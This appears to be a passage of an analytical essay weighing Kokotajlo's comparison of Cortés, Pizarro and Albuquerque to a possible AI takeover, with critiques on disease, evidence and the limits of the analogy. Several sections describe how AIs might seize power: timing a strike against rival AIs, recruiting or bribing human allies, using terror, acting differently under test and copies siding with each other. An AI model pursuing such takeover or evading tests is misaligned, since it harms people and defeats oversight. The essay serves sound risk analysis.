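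Kokotajlo doubts that weapons alone explain the conquests. He doesn't think 500 local warriors, who knew the country far better than the Spanish, would have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He thinks they would have lacked the conquerors' cunning and experience, and he suggests that an AI could make up for its own lack of experience by being more intelligent.

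Conquest by AI might look like a war between groups of people rather than a war between people and machines. Kokotajlo imagines a group with AI advisers defeating groups without them. By the end, the advisers have become the real rulers and are using the people who obey them to suppress the rest.

### How modest was the lead?

The argument is interesting only if the conquerors' lead was modest, because few people doubt that an overwhelming lead would be dangerous. One reader of the essay cited a military historian who considers the weapons of the Americas thousands of years behind those of the Old World. But Kokotajlo has some evidence that the lead was modest. Many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and their enemies nearly wiped them out several times.

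Albuquerque is the clearest case of a modest lead, since some of his opponents had more cannon than he did, but he also conquered the least. Kokotajlo replies that it makes no difference whether Albuquerque took ports or whole civilizations, because he beat much larger forces either way. That is a fair point about battles, but an AI that seized the modern equivalent of a few ports, perhaps some data centres and a bank, would have caused a crisis without taking over the world. The only two conquests that resemble a takeover happened where the invaders' weapons were most unfamiliar and their diseases helped them.

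### Three winners from one corner of Europe

Kokotajlo responds to the objection that he picked his three conquerors because they won. He grants that history contains many great conquerors, and that any one of them might have been lucky or unusually gifted. But he argues that three from the same small region, conquering in three different places within about thirty years, would be a strange coincidence. He had not heard of Albuquerque when he began writing. He predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that a third case would exist, and found Albuquerque after about twenty minutes of searching.

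This is a reasonable argument against pure luck. Something about Spain and Portugal around 1500 made such conquests possible, and it probably wasn't a sudden crop of geniuses. But anyone who searches for a successful conqueror will find one, so the third case adds less than it seems to. The three cases also aren't independent, since the men had similar ships, weapons and methods, and two of them brought the same diseases. When asked at the talk about conquistadors who had failed, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

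### The argument about disease

In a long exchange below the essay, Matthew Barnett objected that Europeans conquered the Americas mostly because of imported diseases, above all smallpox, and that weapons and strategy mattered relatively little. One of his arguments was about Africa. Many African states had weapons no better than those of the Aztecs and Incas, but Europeans could not conquer them until the late nineteenth century, and Barnett attributed this to Africans' immunity to Old World diseases. The example is ambiguous, because tropical diseases were also killing the Europeans and their horses. Kokotajlo pointed out that if illness kept the invaders out, Africa doesn't show that their weapons and cunning would have failed.

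His main reply was that the conquistadors' victories would be nearly as surprising even if disease had already destroyed 90 per cent of their opponents' strength. If those societies were originally 10,000 times the conquistadors' size, they would still have had 1,000 times the conquistadors' nominal strength.

Barnett thought this was the wrong way to count. A state that loses 90 per cent of its people loses more than 90 per cent of its strength, because its chain of command is in ruins and many of the survivors are ill, disabled or nursing someone. He said he could imagine an Inca expedition conquering Madrid in that situation. Another participant suggested that Barnett must think such a state loses something like 99.9 per cent of its power. That would reduce the odds from 10,000 to 1 to 10 to 1, which armies have overcome fairly often.

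Both men were using doubtful figures. The ratio of 10,000 to 1 leaves out Cortés's local allies, and the 90 per cent is roughly the population loss from repeated epidemics over several generations. Kokotajlo later put the loss at the time of the conquests nearer to half and compared it with the Black Death, which killed a similar share of Europeans without enabling small bands of adventurers to take over their kingdoms. This is good evidence that mass death alone does not let a small group take over a state. The situations are not quite the same, however, because nobody in medieval Europe faced invaders who were largely immune.

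Barnett and Kokotajlo disagreed less than it seemed. Barnett accepted that a small group with slight advantages can sometimes take over a large area, but denied that slight advantages are often enough by themselves. In response, Kokotajlo added a caveat to his conclusion, "In times of chaos & disruption, at least". He withdrew the caveat after reading three long history books.

He should have kept the caveat. In all three places, with or without an epidemic, the invaders found people who were already fighting or resenting their rulers. Keeping the caveat would have weakened his argument only slightly, since, as he told Barnett, civil wars and ordinary wars are common.

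### Predictions about a nineteenth-century book

Before he read further, Kokotajlo published predictions about what he would find, so that he could not simply fit the facts to his theory afterwards. He then read William Prescott's histories of the conquests of Mexico and Peru, which date from the 1840s and together run to about 1,400 pages. These were some of the results:

| Prediction | Confidence | Kokotajlo's verdict |
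|---|---|---|
| Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without disease | 80% | Yes |
| Disease helped the Spaniards keep control later | 60% | Probably not in the book |
| The Aztecs understood Spanish weapons and tactics worse than the Spaniards understood theirs | 80% | Yes |
| The Aztecs were at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning | 65% | Unclear |
| Armour mattered most, then horses, steel weapons and guns | 20% | No, horses came first |
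| Pizarro learned from Cortés's example | 90% | Yes, he even interviewed Cortés |
| The Incas knew at most vaguely about the Aztecs' fate | 90% | Yes, they knew nothing |

Publishing the predictions was admirable, and few people who use historical analogies do anything like it. But the predictions were a weak test. Kokotajlo graded them himself, and a reader complained that the criteria were vague. Several were also about what he would conclude, and people are quite good at predicting that they will keep a view they already hold.

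The findings that went against his view are more informative. Cunning was supposed to provide an advantage that weapons could not, but he could not tell whether the Aztecs had less of it than the Spanish, and their intelligence-gathering was better than he expected. The Aztec disadvantage he did find was mostly ignorance of Spanish methods. For example, the Aztecs did not appreciate cannon and ships until they had seen them in action, and they never fully learned to stop horsemen with pikes. He also would not commit to saying that Cortés had a better than even chance of winning without disease. A 10 per cent chance of success would still be alarming if the attacker were an AI, but nine attempts in ten would fail.

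Another problem is that Prescott's history is old. A reader who had compiled a guide to historical analogies objected that much of the evidence was not yet available when Prescott wrote, and that historians then were less aware of their own point of view. Kokotajlo thought the modern books this reader recommended looked more biased, because they set out to argue a lesson, whereas Prescott mainly tried to recount events. But Prescott relied heavily on Spanish accounts, whose writers liked to present themselves as masters of the situation, so his history contains plenty of apparent examples of Spanish cunning.

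### Did the Spaniards really conquer anyone?

The same critic's more basic objection was that these small groups of Europeans hadn't conquered these places. Cortés and Pizarro destroyed two unpopular and fairly new empires with local help, but they had nothing like the control that Germany had over occupied Poland or France in the Second World War. He argued that people see a conquest because they know how things looked centuries later.

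Kokotajlo replied that by this standard Alexander the Great did not conquer Persia. He proposed judging conquest instead by how long the losing side has a realistic chance of throwing the invaders out. If that chance is gone after two years, the conquest took two years, even if its worst consequences take a century to arrive. This test is close to the definition of an AI takeover as an outcome that people can no longer reverse, and it is a good reason not to be reassured by a slow start.

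It also weakens his answer to Barnett. If what matters is whether the Spaniards could still be driven out, disease becomes more important, because it killed many of the people who might later have done so. Manco Inca's siege of Cuzco also suggests that in Peru this was still possible four years after Pizarro arrived. An AI that seized power quickly would likewise need a way to keep it.

### Guns the Aztecs had never seen

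Yudkowsky and Soares use the Aztecs for a different purpose. *Resources for Chapter 6*, part of their book's online supplement, lists the threat from an AI "stuck inside a computer" among the questions answered in the chapter, "We'd Lose". Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a review of the book, summarizes their best guess as an attack with technology people did not know was possible, much as the Aztecs faced guns.

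This is almost the reverse of Kokotajlo's argument, which depends on the conquerors' lead being small. Guns are also a poor example, since historians such as Restall think they had little effect in the conquest of Mexico. The brigantines are a better example, because the Mexica had good reason to think the lake protected them.

The general point holds even though the example is bad. Nobody can list in advance what something much cleverer than themselves would invent. But this is true of any powerful opponent we might imagine, and it cannot show that a particular invention exists or that an AI could get it built.

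### Rivals who cannot afford to wait

Cortés had to worry about other Spaniards, including the force that the governor of Cuba sent to arrest him. James Miller applies this rivalry to AI in *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*. A group of AIs planning to seize power would grow stronger by waiting, but another group might strike first and take the most accessible resources. Each group would therefore keep recalculating the best moment to act.

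For example, suppose a group has a 30 per cent chance of success today and would have a 60 per cent chance in a year if no rival moved first. If the chance of a rival moving first is 20 per cent, waiting gives the group a 48 per cent chance of success (0.8 × 0.6), so it should wait. If the chance of a rival moving first is 60 per cent, waiting gives the group only a 24 per cent chance (0.4 × 0.6), so it should strike now, even though it will probably fail.

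Competition could therefore produce an early attempt that people survive and learn from, or one that fails but still does enormous damage. Miller adds that an AI with strong human support might move sooner, while one that badly needed human cooperation might use terror, as Cortés did, or even torture to get it. An AI that could easily overpower people would not need these methods.

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that many classic arguments about AI risk assume an AI that could take over very easily and in many different ways. An AI with only a modest lead has to weigh its chance of success against what it would lose by failing. Kokotajlo's argument makes takeover seem possible for weaker AIs, but they would be gambling, as Cortés was.

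### Where the comparison breaks down

The conquerors had bodies, and this is their most important difference from AI for the objection that AI is confined to a computer. In Pizarro's ambush at Cajamarca, 168 men did the killing in person. They could not have done it by sending messages, so the ambush doesn't answer the objection that a program has no body.

The siege of Tenochtitlan is more relevant, because about 99 per cent of the attackers were local people whom Cortés could not have forced to fight. He negotiated with their rulers through interpreters, and an AI could also talk to potential allies. But Cortés had military force to offer as well. Tlaxcala's leaders offered him an alliance after fighting his men for several days, by which time they knew what Spanish steel and horses could do for them. An AI would need to offer something worth as much, such as money, secrets or control of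 someone's drones.

An AI is more like the kings of Spain and Portugal than like their captains, because the kings never saw their new possessions and governed them by letter. This shows that a ruler does not have to be present, but the kings' rule depended on a great deal that an AI lacks. The captains were used to obeying a king, wanted titles and offices that only a king could give, and might be hanged if they disobeyed. An AI could have that kind of authority only if people gave it a position in a government, an army or a company.

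Kokotajlo's conquerors also came from outside. They ate local food, but their steel, guns and ships came from Europe, and Spain would have carried on if Mexico had collapsed. An AI's chips and electricity would come from the society it was attacking, so in this respect a takeover by AI would be more like a coup than an invasion. In 1250, for instance, the Mamluks, slave soldiers whom the sultans of Egypt had bought, trained and armed, overthrew the ruling family and took the throne. But the Mamluks had bodies and weapons, so they are no better than Cortés as evidence about what a program without a body could do.

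Because people build AI, they have opportunities to protect themselves that the Aztecs and Incas lacked. Developers can test a model many times in simulated situations to see when it would turn on them, and can ask a second copy how to stop the first. However, the model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, and the second copy may side with the first. People also know how Cortés conquered the Aztecs, whereas the Inca ruler Atahualpa had never heard of him. But AI models have learned from much the same books, and they could use that history as attackers, as Pizarro did against the Incas.

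Some differences favour the AI:

- **Speed.** Cortés needed months to arrange his second attack on Tenochtitlan. A program can write to thousands of possible allies in an afternoon.
- **Copying.** Cortés could not replace the Spaniards he lost until another ship arrived. An AI that still had computers to run on could replace a lost copy almost at once, and pass on what one copy had learned to all the others.
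- **Local knowledge.** Kokotajlo was struck by how little the conquerors knew when they arrived. An AI model already knows the languages, laws and quarrels of the society it would face.
- **Presence.** Cortés had to talk his way into the capital. Companies and governments are bringing AI into their offices of their own accord, and Clark (2026), in *Into the mist*, describes parts of the internet filling up with AI agents that run social media accounts and talk to each other.

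These advantages would be greatest at the start of a conflict. Copying also has a drawback for the AI, because the copies share the same weaknesses and a defense that works against one could work against all of them, whereas Cortés and Pizarro would have had to be defeated separately.

Kokotajlo is also puzzled that the Spaniards exploited their opponents' divisions so much more successfully than the reverse. According to Spanish accounts, Moctezuma did try, sending gifts to the force that had come to arrest Cortés, but Cortés won. Kokotajlo expects competing AIs to be as good as the Spaniards were at joining forces when it matters. That is a guess, and people would have better tools for dividing AIs than Moctezuma had for dividing the Spaniards, since they can train, pay for and switch off the systems.

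### Emus, cats and a lost time traveller

Sceptics also draw comparisons. In Understanding AI, for example, Lee imagines a time traveller who tries to make a gun among the Neanderthals but dies before finishing it. Like Cortés, the traveller is a stranger with superior knowledge, but Cortés arrived with finished weapons and companions who could use them. Lee is therefore right that Cortés would have achieved little with intelligence but no tools.

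An AI's position is somewhere between the two. Like the time traveller, it would arrive without tools, but in a society that sells most of them online. Neanderthals could not have sold the traveller a rifle or made a part from an emailed drawing. The comparison therefore understates an AI's power, at least until it needed something that nobody sells.

Cegłowski's example of Stephen Hawking, who could not have talked a cat into its carrier, has a similar flaw. Hawking would have asked an assistant to do it. A cat also can't read a letter, take a bribe or believe a lie, and those are the main ways an AI would get people to act. Cegłowski anticipates part of this in his talk on Idle Words with a second example, in which the cat belongs to a burly Albert Einstein. Einstein can physically handle the cat, but his intelligence no longer helps once he has to use force, and the cat could do quite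 well against him.

Cegłowski's best example involves whole groups. In 1932 the Australian army took machine guns to Western Australia to kill emus that were damaging farmland. The birds scattered, and the soldiers gave up after little more than a month. Their 986 confirmed kills made almost no difference to the population. Cegłowski concludes that even organized humans with modern weapons can lose to much less intelligent animals.

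People can lose to emus when they are not trying very hard. The army sent only a handful of men, and nobody's survival was at stake. The government later paid local people a bounty for each bird, and in six months of 1934 they claimed more than 57,000 bounties. Paying people who already had guns and knew the area worked far better than sending soldiers. That is also awkward for Cegłowski's argument, because Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI would get things done in roughly the same way, by paying people.

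The outcome in each of these images depends on the equipment and opponents its author chose. Lee takes away the tools, Cegłowski picks an opponent that cannot be bribed or persuaded, and Kokotajlo picks invaders who found allies waiting.

### What one success can prove

The conquest of Mexico provides the existence proof that Kokotajlo mainly wanted. It refutes the general rule that a would-be conqueror must begin with more power than everyone else combined. Cortés never had that much power, and he didn't need it because so many of the people he might have had to fight were on his side. He was lucky and the conquest is badly documented, but a single case is enough to refute a general rule.

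The comparison with conquest bears most on the moderate version of the objection. It shows how a small force can turn a local success into control of a region, provided that enough people join it. It does not refute the strong version, that software without a body can cause no serious physical harm, because Cortés and his men had bodies. The evidence against that version comes from wrecked compressors and fires arranged over Telegram. The comparison also does not answer the dependence version, because Spain did not rely on the Aztecs to keep running, as AI relies on people for electricity.

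The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between showing that an idea deserves to be taken seriously and showing how probable it is. An analogy can do the first without doing the second, and the comparison with conquest does not supply a probability. Kokotajlo mostly respects this distinction, and says at the top of his essay that a set of historical cases "doesn't prove anything about AI, even if it is suggestive".

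How much the conquests should change someone's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover depends on why they doubted it. Someone who put the chance at one in a million because they believed small forces never beat large societies should now put it a good deal higher. But if they put it at one in a hundred because an AI needs power stations, they have no reason to change their estimate, since Cortés's conquest provides almost no evidence about that obstacle.
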